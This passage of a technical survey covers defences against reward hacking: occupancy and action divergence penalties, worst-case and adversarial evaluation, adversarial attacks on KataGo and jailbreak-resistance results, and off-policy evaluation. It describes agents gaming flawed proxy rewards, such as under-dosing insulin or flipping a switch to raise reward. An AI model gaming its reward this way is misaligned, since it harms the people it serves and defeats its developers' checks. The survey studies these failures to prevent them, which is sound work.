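| Action χ² | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 |
| State occupancy KL | −1.34 | −10.24 | −58.4 | 7.07 |
| State occupancy χ² | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.7 | 9.07 |
| State-action occupancy KL | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | 6.86 |
| State-action occupancy χ² | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

The glucose results are the clearest. Without a penalty, the agent did about eight times worse than the base policy. The action penalties prevented this, but even at their best weights they left the patient no better off than under the base policy. State-action χ² achieved about 86% of the improvement from training on the true reward. The researchers illustrate the problem with action penalties using a policy that is a little more likely than the base policy to give slightly less insulin. Its actions stay close to the base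 policy's and each dose looks normal, but the shortfall accumulates and the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range.

The best occupancy penalty also outperformed the action penalties in the pandemic results, but the gains were much smaller. It achieved about a fifth of the improvement available from the true reward, while the action penalties achieved almost none.

In the traffic experiment, both action penalties worked well, while state occupancy χ² barely improved on the base policy. State occupancy KL had a good median of −1.34, but its standard deviation across the five runs was 22.6. That is about what we would see if four runs stayed near the median and the fifth fell to −58, the level without any penalty. If that happened, a developer who trained only once could have gotten the fifth run.

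The results were also sensitive to the penalty's weight. In the traffic simulator, state-action χ² gave its best result at a weight of 0.00004. At half that weight the median was still −1.35 but the runs varied enormously, and at a quarter of it the median was −54. The action penalties showed a similarly sharp drop. The table reports results at the best weight, but finding that weight requires knowing the true reward, which a developer who relies on a proxy usually doesn't know. The theorem suggests a weight for χ², but calculating it requires knowing the correlation between the true and proxy rewards.

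### Why the two penalties coincide in chat

The chat environment can't show whether it is better to compare occupancy or actions, because the two penalties are the same for a single response. The prompt is the state and the whole response is the action. The model doesn't affect which prompts it receives, so both policies have the same state occupancy and can differ only in their responses. The environment can still be used to compare χ² with KL. The median true reward was 16.94 with χ², 16.81 with KL and 16.37 for the base policy. KL was less reliable. In one of its five runs, a language model judge preferred the trained model's answers to the base model's only 12% of the time, while with χ² the figure was between 52% and 54% in every run.

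If each token counts as a separate action, KL penalties summed over tokens are also equal, because only one sequence of tokens can lead to a given text and the chain rule applies.

Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two penalties to differ for language models that use tools or hold longer conversations. Their proof assumes a deterministic environment, which is stricter than necessary. If the state is the full transcript, a tool's results have the same probabilities whichever model called it, so they cancel, as in the chain rule. The penalties differ when more than one history can lead to the same state. For example, an evaluator might record only which files exist on a server at each step. Two agents could then reach the same state through different commands, and one extra deletion would change the state for the rest of the run.

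### Estimating an occupancy

We can calculate each policy's occupancy exactly in the road world, but in a large environment the evaluator has to estimate it from samples that may never repeat. Two batches of 100 long answers from the same language model could easily have no answer in common. Counting answers directly would then give a TV of 1 between the model and itself.

The usual solution is to train a discriminator, a network that predicts which policy produced a given state and action. If it learns perfectly from equal amounts of data from both policies, its predicted odds equal the ratio of their occupancies. Laidlaw and colleagues retrained a discriminator throughout training and used its output to calculate the penalty. They compared its estimates with the exact ratios for one policy in the glucose simulator and found a good match.

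However, Xu and colleagues point out that some divergences estimated from samples may be far from their true values even with many samples. A simpler discriminator gives more reliable estimates but may miss differences that matter. For instance, one that sees only a car's speed couldn't tell waiting in Pit from waiting at a red light.

Another problem is that χ² and KL are infinite if the agent ever visits a state that the reference never visits. Even one step in Pit is enough, so the theorem excludes agents A, B and D. In practice, a discriminator gives finite estimates. Laidlaw and colleagues also capped its effect on the reward and discarded the highest and lowest 1% of values when estimating χ². These measures kept training stable, but discarding values would be dangerous in an evaluation. If an agent spent 0.5% of its time in Pit, all of those steps could be removed. TV is always finite,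 so it avoids this problem.

### Good and bad novelty

Occupancy divergence doesn't distinguish a harmful new state from a beneficial one. Suppose D's rare turns led to a Bridge that pays 2 per step instead of to Pit, which pays nothing. D's occupancy TV would still be 0.368, but it would earn 368 more than the reference instead of 368 less. Laidlaw and colleagues acknowledge that their own guarantee can't cover an improvement that requires doing something the base policy never does.

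In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) tested how often this problem arises in four gridworlds. They propose a different defence, which predicts how each new experience would change the agent's behavior and then decides whether to learn from it. To compare this with an occupancy penalty, they trained three policies: a safe one that stopped learning early (Frozen), one trained on the flawed reward (Hacking) and one trained on the true reward (Oracle). Frozen was the reference. They then checked whether any weight on the occupancy penalty would give Oracle a higher penalised score than both of the others.

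Suppose that Frozen earns 10 points of the flawed reward, Oracle 14 and Hacking 30, and that Oracle's divergence from Frozen is 2 and Hacking's is 4. Oracle beats Frozen only if the penalty's weight is below 2, because a higher weight would outweigh its extra 4 points. But Oracle beats Hacking only if the weight is above 8, so no weight works. If Hacking's divergence were 12, any weight between 1.6 and 2 would work. The penalty can succeed only if the hacking policy is far enough further from the reference than the good policy to outweigh its extra reward.

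The table shows the percentage of ten training runs in which a suitable weight existed. The researchers derived each policy's actions from its estimated action values in two ways. "Softmax" makes better actions more likely, while "ε-greedy" chooses at random 5% of the time and otherwise takes the best action.

| Action choice | Divergence | Box Moving | Absent Supervisor | Tomato Watering | Rocks and Diamonds |
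| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Softmax | √χ² | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Softmax | KL | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| ε-greedy | √χ² | 60% | 40% | 30% | 0% |
| ε-greedy | KL | 40% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

Across the whole table, a suitable weight existed in 42 of 160 cases. This count is generous because the weight could be different for every run. Rocks and Diamonds never had a suitable weight, probably because its hack is so rewarding. Flipping a switch changes the reward for collecting a rock from −1 to 10, while collecting a diamond gives only 1. In Box Moving, the result changed from 0% to 60% just because the policies chose their actions differently, so the exact percentages don't mean much.

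The test also covers only three finished policies. Training with a penalty might find another policy that improves on Frozen without hacking, even if it falls short of Oracle. Laidlaw and colleagues' pandemic results were like this. Opryshko and colleagues didn't test action penalties, so their results give no reason to prefer them.

The two papers seem to disagree most about the tomato-watering task, where Laidlaw and colleagues' occupancy penalties worked very well. This is probably because the papers used different reference policies. Laidlaw and colleagues trained theirs on the true reward and then added a 10% chance of a random action, so a very good policy was close to the reference. Opryshko and colleagues used a policy that had learned in a safe version of the world and then stopped learning, so the good policy was further from the reference.

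## When should the states be chosen by an adversary?

An evaluator should let an adversary choose the states when a single bad decision could do lasting damage, or when someone would benefit from steering the agent into states where it behaves badly. The other measures weight states by how often the two policies visit them in normal operation, so a state that occurs once in a million steps barely affects the result. Worst-case divergence gives such a state full weight if the agent acts differently from the reference policy there.

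"Worst-case" can mean the largest difference over every possible state, over the states that can arise under stated limits, or over the states that a particular search or opponent has found. The table compares several of these sets in the road world. The last row is for the agent from the wind example, which never leaves Road by choice but would stay in Ditch.

| Agent | Largest TV over all states | Over states the agent reaches alone | Over states it reaches if another driver can push it into Ditch |
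| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: leaves rarely, never returns | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B: leaves often, returns at once | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| C: differs only in Vault | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| D: leaves rarely, cannot return | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Wind agent | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The wind agent's maximum divergence is 0 over the states it reaches alone, but 1 if another driver can push it off the road. A maximum over reachable states therefore means little unless the evaluator specifies what everyone else in the environment can do.

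A search gives only a lower bound on the true maximum, so it can show that an agent exceeds a limit but can't show that the agent stays within it. If an evaluator runs Agent A once, there is a 37% chance that the agent stays on Road the whole time, in which case the largest difference found is 0.001 instead of 1.

### What a limit at every state guarantees

Suppose that the TV is at most α at every state. As before, each step earns between 0 and 1, and an action affects only later steps. We can pair the two policies' random choices, as Schulman and colleagues do, so that they differ at any step with probability at most α. At step t, the policies can be in different states only if they have already disagreed at one of the t − 1 earlier steps, which has probability at most α(t − 1). Adding up the steps gives

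Value loss ≤ α × [0 + 1 + … + (H − 1)] = αH(H − 1)/2

The formula is the same as for disagreement on the reference's states, but it applies to many more situations. A measurement from logs applies only to the starting states and environment in which the reference ran. A limit at every state holds for any starting state and any environment, provided both policies face the same one. If wind blows the car into Ditch, an agent with an α of 0.001 drives back at least 999 times in 1,000, even if nobody considered wind during testing.

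Agent D loses as much as the limit permits, and it drives into Pit in 63% of runs. Because α applies at each state separately, the chance of no disagreement before step t is at least (1 − α)^(t−1). Using this in the sum gives a maximum loss of 367.7 when α is 0.001 and H is 1,000, which is exactly what D loses.

The guarantee is also only relative to the reference. If the reference always waited when in Ditch, an agent that copied it would have a value loss of 0 in the wind, even though both cars would sit in Ditch and earn nothing.

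When there are too many states to check, testing can't establish that the difference is at most α in all of them, so developers have to build that limit into the system. Kakade and Langford's mixtures do this by following the old policy with probability at least 1 − α in every state. A developer could also run the reference policy alongside the agent and let the reference take over whenever the difference at the current state exceeds α. This requires a reference that behaves sensibly in unfamiliar states, and it blocks good changes as well as bad ones.

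### Trust regions: a proof with the maximum, a method with the average

Trust-region methods limit how far a policy may move in one round of reinforcement learning. The learner has data only from the old policy, so it has to estimate how well the new one will do. Schulman and colleagues estimate this from each action's advantage, which is how much better the action is than the old policy's average choice in the same state. They average the advantages of the new policy's actions over the states that the old policy visited, although the new policy will visit somewhat different ones.

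This estimate correctly accounts for the first time that the policies disagree. It goes wrong only when they disagree more than once, so its error shrinks with the square of α:

Error ≤ 4γK × α² / (1 − γ)²

Here γ is the discount factor and K is the largest absolute advantage of any action in any state. The squared TV never exceeds the KL, so the formula also holds with the maximum KL in place of α².

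With a γ of 0.99, the formula multiplies the maximum KL by 39,600 × K. In their robot experiments, Schulman and colleagues allowed an average KL of 0.01 per update. If the maximum were also 0.01 and K were 1, the error bound would be 396, although a policy that earns up to 1 per step can collect at most 100 in discounted reward. Updates small enough to make the bound useful would make learning very slow, so the working algorithm drops the theorem's penalty and sets a fixed limit on the average KL.

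The evidence that the average works about as well as the maximum comes from one task, balancing a pole on a moving cart, because the maximum was intractable on the others. The version with the maximum learned somewhat more slowly. But the policy was a linear rule with only six parameters, which limits how far it can act normally in familiar states and wildly in others. A neural network can do this much more easily, so the result is weak evidence about the cases in which the average and the maximum would differ most.

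Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, proved a bound that uses the average directly. With the reference as the old policy and the agent as the new one, it becomes

Value loss ≤ [G + 2γM/(1 − γ) × reference-state TV] / (1 − γ)

G is the action value that the agent loses through its choices, averaged over the reference's states. M is the largest expected advantage, in magnitude, of the agent's choices at any single state. The bound still contains a maximum over states, but the maximum now measures consequences instead of differences in actions.

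This works better in the road world than worst-case TV does. C's bound is 0, because the formula multiplies M by a reference-state TV of 0. With a γ of 0.99, D and A both have a discounted loss of 9.0, and their bounds are 11.9 and 19.7. However, A's M of 0.99 comes from its behavior in Ditch, a state that doesn't appear in the reference's logs. An evaluator who knew only that no decision in this world can lose more than 99 would get a bound of about 1,960, when the total reward is 100.

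Achiam and colleagues also calculate that a single trust-region update with a KL limit of 0.01 and a γ of 0.99 could lose up to 1,400M in performance. This bound is informative only if M is below about 0.07. They acknowledge that updates with the full guarantee would be too small in practice. Their proof gives a reason to average over the old policy's states, but the evidence that larger, useful updates are safe still comes from experiments. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) extends the approach to long-run average reward, but assumes that the process is ergodic. This normally means that every state stays reachable from every other, which excludes a state like Pit.

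### Searching for failures that random tests miss

An evaluator can search for bad outcomes instead of large differences in actions. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) did this in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* with two kinds of simulated agent, one that drove a car on randomly generated tracks and one that kept a humanoid body standing from a random starting pose. The evaluator could choose the track or pose and then run the agent, which failed if it hit a wall or fell over.

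The typical humanoid agent fell only once in 110,000 attempts, so there were few failures to guide a search. The researchers trained a failure predictor on records from the agent's own training, when earlier, weaker versions fell much more often. For each test, their search drew many starts from the usual distribution and ran the agent from the one with the highest predicted chance of failure. The table gives the expected number of attempts before the first failure, as a median over five agents.

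| How the evaluator chose starts | Driving | Humanoid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At random | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Using the failure predictor | 5 | 33 |

For the humanoid, the search cut the expected time to find a fall from 77 hours to 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor. With random starts, a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall required over 300,000 attempts, more than the agent made during training. The researchers also tried a simpler method, repeating the starts that had caused failures during training. It usually beat random testing, but it found no failures for one humanoid agent, because the agent had learned to handle those starts.

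Failures found this way don't directly show how often the agent fails in normal use, but the evaluator can correct for the choice of starts. Suppose one start in 1,000 is difficult, and an agent fails on 10% of difficult starts and never on others. Its true failure rate is one in 10,000, so 1,000 random tests would probably produce no failures. If the evaluator takes half of the 1,000 tests from difficult starts, about 50 will fail. Difficult starts are then 500 times as common as in normal use, so the evaluator counts each failure as 1/500 of a failure. The total is about 0.1 failures in 1,000 tests, which matches the true rate of one in 10,000.

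Uesato and colleagues used the predictor's scores to set these weights. They needed 15,000 attempts instead of 510,000 to estimate the humanoid's true failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% confidence. They also tried to find the most reliable of 50 versions of the humanoid agent. After random testing, 36 had never failed and so could not be ranked, whereas with the weighted tests they found a version that was over three times more reliable.

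The method works only if weaker agents fail in ways similar to the final agent. If the final agent learned late in training to drive into Pit for a reward, no weaker agent would have the same fault, and the predictor would miss it. The researchers also restricted the search to starts that occur in the normal distribution, so their results don't cover new conditions, such as wind on a road that never had any.

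The result also depends on what the adversary searches for. In the road world, a search for the largest TV would find C's harmless behavior in Vault and give only 0.001 for D. A search for lost reward would pass over C and find D's trips into Pit. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) makes a similar comparison for models that learn a board game from sequences of moves. Each adversary plays legal moves and tries to make the model reply with an illegal one. One adversary chooses the move after which an illegal reply is most probable. Another chooses the move to which the model assigns the lowest probability, which leads to unfamiliar positions but doesn't directly target errors. The baseline is an opponent that plays random legal moves.

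### What an opponent found in Go

The states an agent reaches also depend on who else is acting. KataGo, a leading program for the board game Go, learned by playing against itself, so it trained mostly on positions that two copies of KataGo would produce. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained opponents to beat it. They could query KataGo's network for its move in any position but couldn't see its weights.

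The researchers' first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was leading. It won 99.9% of games against a version of KataGo that didn't look ahead. Training it took 0.13% as much computation as training KataGo. After the researchers added a rule against early passing, this adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

They repeated the training against the improved version and found a different weakness. The new adversary led KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. It won 95.7% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move (a measure of how far it searches ahead), a setting at which the researchers estimate KataGo plays far beyond human strength. With ten million visits, and without the passing rule, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. The adversary was generally a poor player and lost to human amateurs. KataGo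 typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the capture.

All of these positions arose from legal play. Wang and colleagues contrast this with a study by Lan and colleagues, who made KataGo play badly by adding two stones to the board. The resulting move history implied that KataGo had chosen a poor move on its previous turn, so the position might never occur in a real game. The ring attack, however, was easy to reproduce in real games. A human expert learned it from game records and won over 90% of games against a highly ranked KataGo bot. KataGo had been public since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before their deliberate search found it.

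KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its training games from ring positions. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defence and a more intensive one of their own in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). For their own defence, they ran nine rounds, each time training KataGo against the latest adversary and then training the adversary against the new KataGo.

| Defence | New attack | Attack's win rate | KataGo's visits per move |
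| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rule against early passing | Ring capture | 95.7% | 4,096 |
| Training on ring positions, to December 2023 | Tricks KataGo into giving up two stones | 91% | 512 |
| Training on ring positions, to May 2024 | Capture of a larger ring | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Another ring capture | 81% | 512 |

Each defence worked well against the attack it was designed for. After the nine rounds, KataGo lost only a few percent of its games to adversaries it had trained against. But a new adversary then beat it using less than 5% of the computation used to train the defended program. Tseng and colleagues also built a professional-level program with a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network, and it also lost to ring attacks.

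The defences did make attacks harder. With 65,536 visits, the program from the nine rounds lost 42% of games to its final adversary, while the original KataGo lost 72% with over a hundred times as many visits. In 2025, *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* still cited the original win rate of over 97% as evidence that strong agents are exploitable. That figure applies to a 2022 network, and later versions defend well against the same adversary. The 2024 results are better evidence that defences fail to generalise to new attacks.

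Recent work on language models also found partial protection. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) trains a model together with an attacker that tries to get harmful answers from it. The researchers then tested the finished model with attacks that adapted to it, which a fixed list of prompts can't do. For one of the two models they tested, the success rate fell from 45.0% to 7.2% for an attack called PAIR, and from 61.6% to 25.3% for GCG, an attack that doesn't keep its prompts readable. These rates measure resistance to particular attackers and don't show how often ordinary users would get harmful answers.

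### Imitating experts in a game

Perfect imitation doesn't protect an agent from an opponent. *Matching Multiple Experts* (Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr, 2026) studies agents that learn a game from demonstrations by several experts. It proves that if the agents' state-action occupancy exactly matches the experts', the agents visit the same states and act identically in all of them. This would be enough for a single agent in an unchanging environment, because the agent would never leave the states that the experts visited. In a game, another player can change its behavior and move the game into a state that the experts never visited, where the demonstrations don't show how to act.

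Bergerault and colleagues adapt an example by Tang and colleagues in which the experts always stay in one part of the game and the imitators copy them perfectly there. A player who deviates can take the game to a state the experts never visit, where the imitator's response gives the deviator a high reward. The possible gain from deviating grows in proportion to the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), even though the imitation error is zero.

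The wind agent has the same weakness. Its occupancy matches the reference's exactly while it drives alone. But if another driver earns 1 for every step the car spends in Ditch, that driver can push the car off the road at the first step and collect 999. The reference would drive back at once, so the other driver would have to keep pushing it off.

Exact imitation is safe if the experts visit every state, because no state is then unfamiliar. But even in games where exact imitation would be safe, small errors can completely change an opponent's best strategy. The researchers prove a useful bound for games in which every expert has a dominant strategy, one that is best whatever the others do. In these games, an opponent exploits the imitators most effectively by playing like an expert, so it gains nothing extra by looking for unusual states.

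For n players whose imitation error is ε, the most that any player could gain by deviating is

2nε / (1 − γ)²

Here ε is twice the reference-state TV of the player with the largest error. With two players and a γ of 0.99, the gain could be as high as 200. Keeping it below 1 requires a TV of at most 0.0000125, or about one disagreement in 80,000 decisions. Many competitive games have no dominant strategies, so even this bound doesn't apply to them.

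### Low stakes and high stakes

*Low-Stakes Alignment*, a 2021 essay by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, distinguishes low-stakes from high-stakes situations, which helps an evaluator decide when an adversary is needed. A situation is low-stakes if no single decision or small group of decisions matters much. Developers can then watch the deployed agent, label its mistakes and keep retraining it. Good average performance on the states the agent visits is enough, because a new kind of mistake does only a little damage before the developers correct it. In a high-stakes situation, one decision can cause irreversible damage before the developers can correct the agent.

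The low-stakes argument amounts to a simple limit. If each bad decision costs at most c, each new kind of mistake affects at most k decisions before a correction takes effect, and m kinds of mistake appear, then

Total loss ≤ c × k × m

Agent A fits this well. It loses 1 for each step it spends in Ditch, so a supervisor who corrects it after ten steps limits the loss to about ten. Agent D doesn't fit, because it can lose 999 the first time it turns into Pit, and no later correction recovers that loss.

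A small c isn't enough if k is large. Thousands of copies of one model may make the same mistake at the same time, so even a quick correction would come after many bad decisions. Someone also has to recognise the mistake. A reviewer who checked recommendations one at a time from the news recommender that Krueger and colleagues simulated might never find anything to correct.

Go tests whether m stays small. The stakes are very low, because a lost game does almost no harm and developers can retrain the program. Corrections worked against known attacks, but attackers kept finding new ones with a fraction of the resources the defenders used. Someone who accepts Christiano's argument can reply that each attack still did little harm before developers could respond, which is all the argument requires. That reply is reasonable for Go, but it weakens as the number of attackers grows or as each success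 becomes more valuable to them.

As an example of high stakes, Uesato and colleagues describe a company that thinks one accident caused by its car would outweigh 100 million miles of faultless driving. To show with 95% confidence that accidents are rarer than one per 100 million miles, the company would need about 300 million test miles without one. An average over the agent's own states can't realistically provide this evidence. Worst-case TV doesn't solve the problem either, because it is only 0.001 for D, so an evaluator has to search for serious consequences.

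Whether a failure is irreversible depends partly on what we count. D ruins one run, but if that run is one delivery among 10,000, the company can retrain the agent after the first loss with little effect on the business. If the car was carrying a passenger, however, retraining can't undo any harm to them.

A stronger objection is that a search can't provide enough assurance when the stakes are high, because it finds only a lower limit on the worst case. Suppose an agent misbehaves only when it sees the factors of a number too large for anyone to factor today. That state could one day occur in deployment, but no evaluator can construct it now. The best reply is that searching is still far better than waiting for failures to appear by chance, as the humanoid tests showed.

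Developers can also reduce the harm that bad actions cause, for example by keeping backups or requiring a person to approve deletions. A barrier in front of Pit would make D's rare turns harmless. This works only for dangers that developers have identified. The rule against early passing completely stopped the attack it was written for, but it did not protect KataGo against the ring capture.

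## Can logs from the reference policy be reweighted to the agent's states?

An evaluator can reweight the reference's logs to the agent's states, but only if the logs contain enough examples of those states and of the actions the agent would take there. Off-policy evaluation uses one policy's data to estimate how another would perform. It appeals to organizations that can't safely run a policy before evaluating it, such as a hospital with a new rule for choosing treatments.

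The idea is to count a logged state more heavily if the agent visits it more often than the reference does:

Own-state divergence = Σ reference's occupancy of s × ratio(s) × D(s)

Here ratio(s) is the agent's occupancy of state s divided by the reference's. The same reweighting works for rewards. But the evaluator doesn't know the ratio, because measuring the agent's occupancy normally requires running the agent.

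### Reweighting whole runs

Trajectory importance sampling gets around this by weighting whole runs instead of states. As with whole-run KL, dividing the agent's probability for a run by the reference's cancels the starting state and the environment. This leaves

Weight of a run = product over steps of [agent's probability of the logged action / reference's probability of it]

The evaluator can calculate each logged run's weight from the two policies without knowing how the environment works. Multiplying each run's reward by its weight and averaging the results gives an estimate of the agent's reward. The estimate is correct on average if the reference policy could have produced every run that the agent could.

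A single estimate may still be far from that average. Suppose that every step is a fork at which the reference turns left half the time and the agent turns left 61% of the time. The χ² divergence between their choices is about 0.05, which means that the squared ratio averages 1.05 over the reference's choices. If the steps are independent, the squared weight of a run averages 1.05^H. The weight itself always averages 1, so as H grows, a few runs get enormous weights and the rest count for almost nothing. The effective sample size measures how many equally weighted runs would be as informative:

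Effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights), which is roughly n / 1.05^H for n runs

Over 100 steps, the divisor is 1.05^100, or about 130, so 10,000 logged runs have an effective sample size of about 76. Over 1,000 steps, the divisor is about 10^21, and no log could be large enough. *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2018) named this problem the "curse of horizon". Dividing by the total weight, or weighting each reward only by the decisions that came before it, often reduces the variance, but the variance can still grow exponentially with the number of steps.

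### Three remedies

A doubly robust estimator starts with a prediction of the agent's reward and uses the logs to correct it. For a single decision, the formula is

Estimate = predicted reward + average of [weight × (actual reward − predicted reward)]

The estimate is correct on average if either the predictions or the weights are right, because the correction averages zero when the predictions are right and removes their errors on average when the weights are right. But the formula still contains the weights, so over long runs the estimate can be as noisy as importance sampling wherever the predictions are poor.

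Liu, Tang and colleagues instead estimate the ratio of occupancies directly, which avoids the long product. Their example is a ring of states. Suppose the reference moves clockwise with probability 0.6 and the agent moves anticlockwise with probability 0.6. Over 100 steps, whole-run weights shrink the effective sample by a factor of about five million. But both policies spend equal time in every state, as on the roundabout, so the ratio of occupancies is always 1. The weights then include only the ratio for the current action, which shrinks the effective sample by a factor of 1.17.

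To find the ratios in general, they use the fact that the agent's time in each state must match the flow into that state from others. Their method searches for ratios that satisfy this balance on the logged transitions, after adjusting each transition for how likely the agent is to take the logged action. The theorem behind it assumes that the reference spends some time in every state.

The remaining approach is to learn a model of the environment from the logs and run the agent inside it. This needs no reweighting, but the model has to predict what follows each of the agent's actions, and a wrong prediction affects every later step of the simulated run.

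### Why none of them works without coverage

In the original road world, every logged run consists of 1,000 steps on Road. Agent A gives this run a probability of 0.368, so importance sampling estimates A's reward at 368, but A earns 632. Dividing by the total weight gives a worse estimate of 1,000 for every agent, because all the weights are equal. Weighting each reward by the earlier decisions gives 632 for A, which is correct only because A earns nothing after leaving Road. B soon returns to Road, so the same method gives 10 for B instead of 909.

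No other way of using these logs would help. Suppose A has a twin that leaves Road equally often but always returns at once. The two agents have the same action probabilities at every logged state, so the logs can't be used to tell them apart, yet A loses 368 and its twin loses about 1. An evaluator could distinguish them by checking each policy's action probabilities in Ditch, but would first have to know that Ditch exists. Even complete knowledge of the agent may not be enough, because Agent D's turn could lead to Pit or to the higher-reward Bridge, and the reference's logs would be the same in either case.

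The logs can still give a range for average reward. A earns an average of 632 before it leaves the logged states. If each of the remaining 368 steps could earn anything from 0 to 1, A's average reward must be between 632 and 1,000. For B, which typically leaves within about the first ten steps, the range is 10 to 1,000.

A little coverage may not help much. In the softened road world, the reference spends an average of 0.1 steps per run in Ditch and the agent spends 284, so the ratio of occupancies is large but finite, at 2,840. A log of 10,000 reference runs would contain about 1,000 steps in Ditch. But the agent nearly always stays there, while the reference stays only once in 1,000 visits. The log would therefore contain about one example of what happens when a car stays in Ditch, and the evaluator would have to estimate more than a quarter of the agent's time from that example.

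### Three regimes of coverage

Spencer and colleagues use coverage to explain when plain imitation works. They distinguish three regimes, assuming unlimited data from the expert:

| Regime | Can the learner copy the expert exactly? | Largest ratio of learner's to expert's occupancy | Value loss of plain imitation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | Yes | Any | 0 |
| Goldilocks | No | At most C | At most min(HCμε, H²ε) |
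| Hard | No | Infinite | Up to H²ε |

Coverage doesn't matter in the easy regime, because the learner has no exit states. In the Goldilocks regime, the learner visits any state at most C times as often as the expert does, so if disagreement averages ε on the expert's states, it averages at most Cε on the learner's. The own-state bound then becomes HCμε, where H is the number of steps and μ is recoverability. With 1,000 steps, an ε of 0.001, a C of 10 and a μ of 1, this limits the loss to 10 instead of 1,000. The improvement disappears once Cμ exceeds H, as it does with the softened road's ratio of 2,840.

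Spencer and colleagues also show how to remove the factor C during training. They run the learner in a simulator to find which states it visits, estimate the ratios, and retrain it on the expert's existing logs, weighted by those ratios. If the ratios are accurate, the limit falls to about Hμε without new labels from the expert. An evaluator with a simulator could use the same weights to estimate own-state divergence when the reference is a person who is no longer available.

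In the hard regime, the logs lack the data that reweighting would need, and Spencer and colleagues argue that only interaction with the expert, as in DAgger, can avoid quadratic growth in the worst case. They suspect that many real problems fall in the Goldilocks regime, but the standard control tasks they tried were too easy to test this.

### Checking coverage first

An evaluator can check whether the weights average 1, as they should if the logs cover all the agent's runs. Agent A's weights average 0.368. The missing 0.632 is the probability that, during a run, A does something the reference never does. Dividing by the total weight hides this gap, so the evaluator should check the average first.

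Effective sample size is a less reliable check. In the original road world it is 100% for A, because all the weights are equal. In the softened version, about 90% of the reference's runs never leave Road and have a weight of 0.41, while nearly all the others have a weight close to 0. The measured effective sample size is therefore about 90%, which looks excellent. The runs that would reveal the problem have very large weights, but they are so rare that the log is unlikely to contain any.

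Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, found the same thing with real language models. They compared five systems on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots, using GPT-5's grades as the standard. Stabilising the importance weights raised the effective sample size from under 1% to over 80%, but the method still picked the better of two systems only 47% of the time, no better than guessing. Errors in the calculated text probabilities also made the weights unreliable. One system was a copy of the one that produced the logs, so its effective sample size before stabilisation should have been 100%, but these errors reduced it to 26%.

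Landesberg and Narayan propose another check, called target-typicality coverage. The evaluator samples responses from the agent, measures how probable each response's tokens are on average under the agent's policy, and sets a threshold that 90% of the responses meet. The score is the share of logged responses that also meet this threshold. They recommend a score of at least 70% before relying on logs. Systems that differed meaningfully from the logged one scored 19–49%.

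This check would still miss Agent A's problem. The logged run is A's most likely run, so the whole log would count as typical and the score would be 100%. The check tests whether the logs resemble the agent's behavior, not whether they cover all of it. Landesberg and Narayan also compare the distributions of the two systems' scores, using a measure of overlap that should be at least 0.85. If the scores are total rewards, the overlap between A and the reference is 0.61, so A would fail, but the evaluator would have to run A to get its scores.

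For single chat responses, running the agent is a better option than reweighting logs. Generating text is cheap but grading it well is expensive, so Landesberg and Narayan had each system write new answers and graded them with a cheap language model, calibrated against a small set of GPT-5's grades. This method picked the better system 94.4% of the time on average. Adding the logs through a doubly robust version did not improve accuracy, which was 94.1%.

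The calibration also has a coverage problem, because it is based on the original system's answers. For a system instructed to be unhelpful, the calibrated judge's scores were 0.31 too high on average. The researchers detected this by having GPT-5 grade a small sample of that system's answers.

*OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) reuses human grades of an older model's answers to evaluate a newer model. It matches graded answers to the new model's ungraded ones by meaning, so it doesn't need to calculate text probabilities. In the paper's experiments, it beat the methods it was compared with. The method depends on answers with similar meanings deserving similar corrections. This could fail when a small difference matters a lot, such as between archiving a folder and deleting it.

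### Learned worlds for language-model agents

Generating new responses is no longer an easy solution when an agent uses tools, because its actions can have real effects. Some benchmarks avoid these effects by scoring each action separately against recorded human behavior. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) describes how Mind2Web shows the agent saved copies of websites and compares its next action with the one a person took. This is a reference-state measurement, so the agent never sees the results of its own mistakes.

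A learned model of the environment can supply those results. In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained language models to predict how text-based environments respond, using 40,000 to 70,000 GPT-4o runs per environment. They then ran seven agents in both the learned and the real environments. Agents do household tasks in ALFWorld, run simple science experiments in ScienceWorld, and buy products from a simulated online shop in WebShop. The table gives success rates in percent for one of the two trained models.

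| Agent | ALFWorld: real | ALFWorld: learned | ScienceWorld: real | ScienceWorld: learned | WebShop: real | WebShop: learned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4-turbo | 74.2 | 62.6 | 36.8 | 50.0 | 17.7 | 14.9 |
| GPT-5 | 91.0 | 84.6 | 68.2 | 64.1 | 51.0 | 33.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82.0 | 76.0 | 66.0 | 45.6 | 61.0 | 49.0 |
| Average of all seven | 61.5 | 58.2 | 45.4 | 42.1 | 30.2 | 21.8 |

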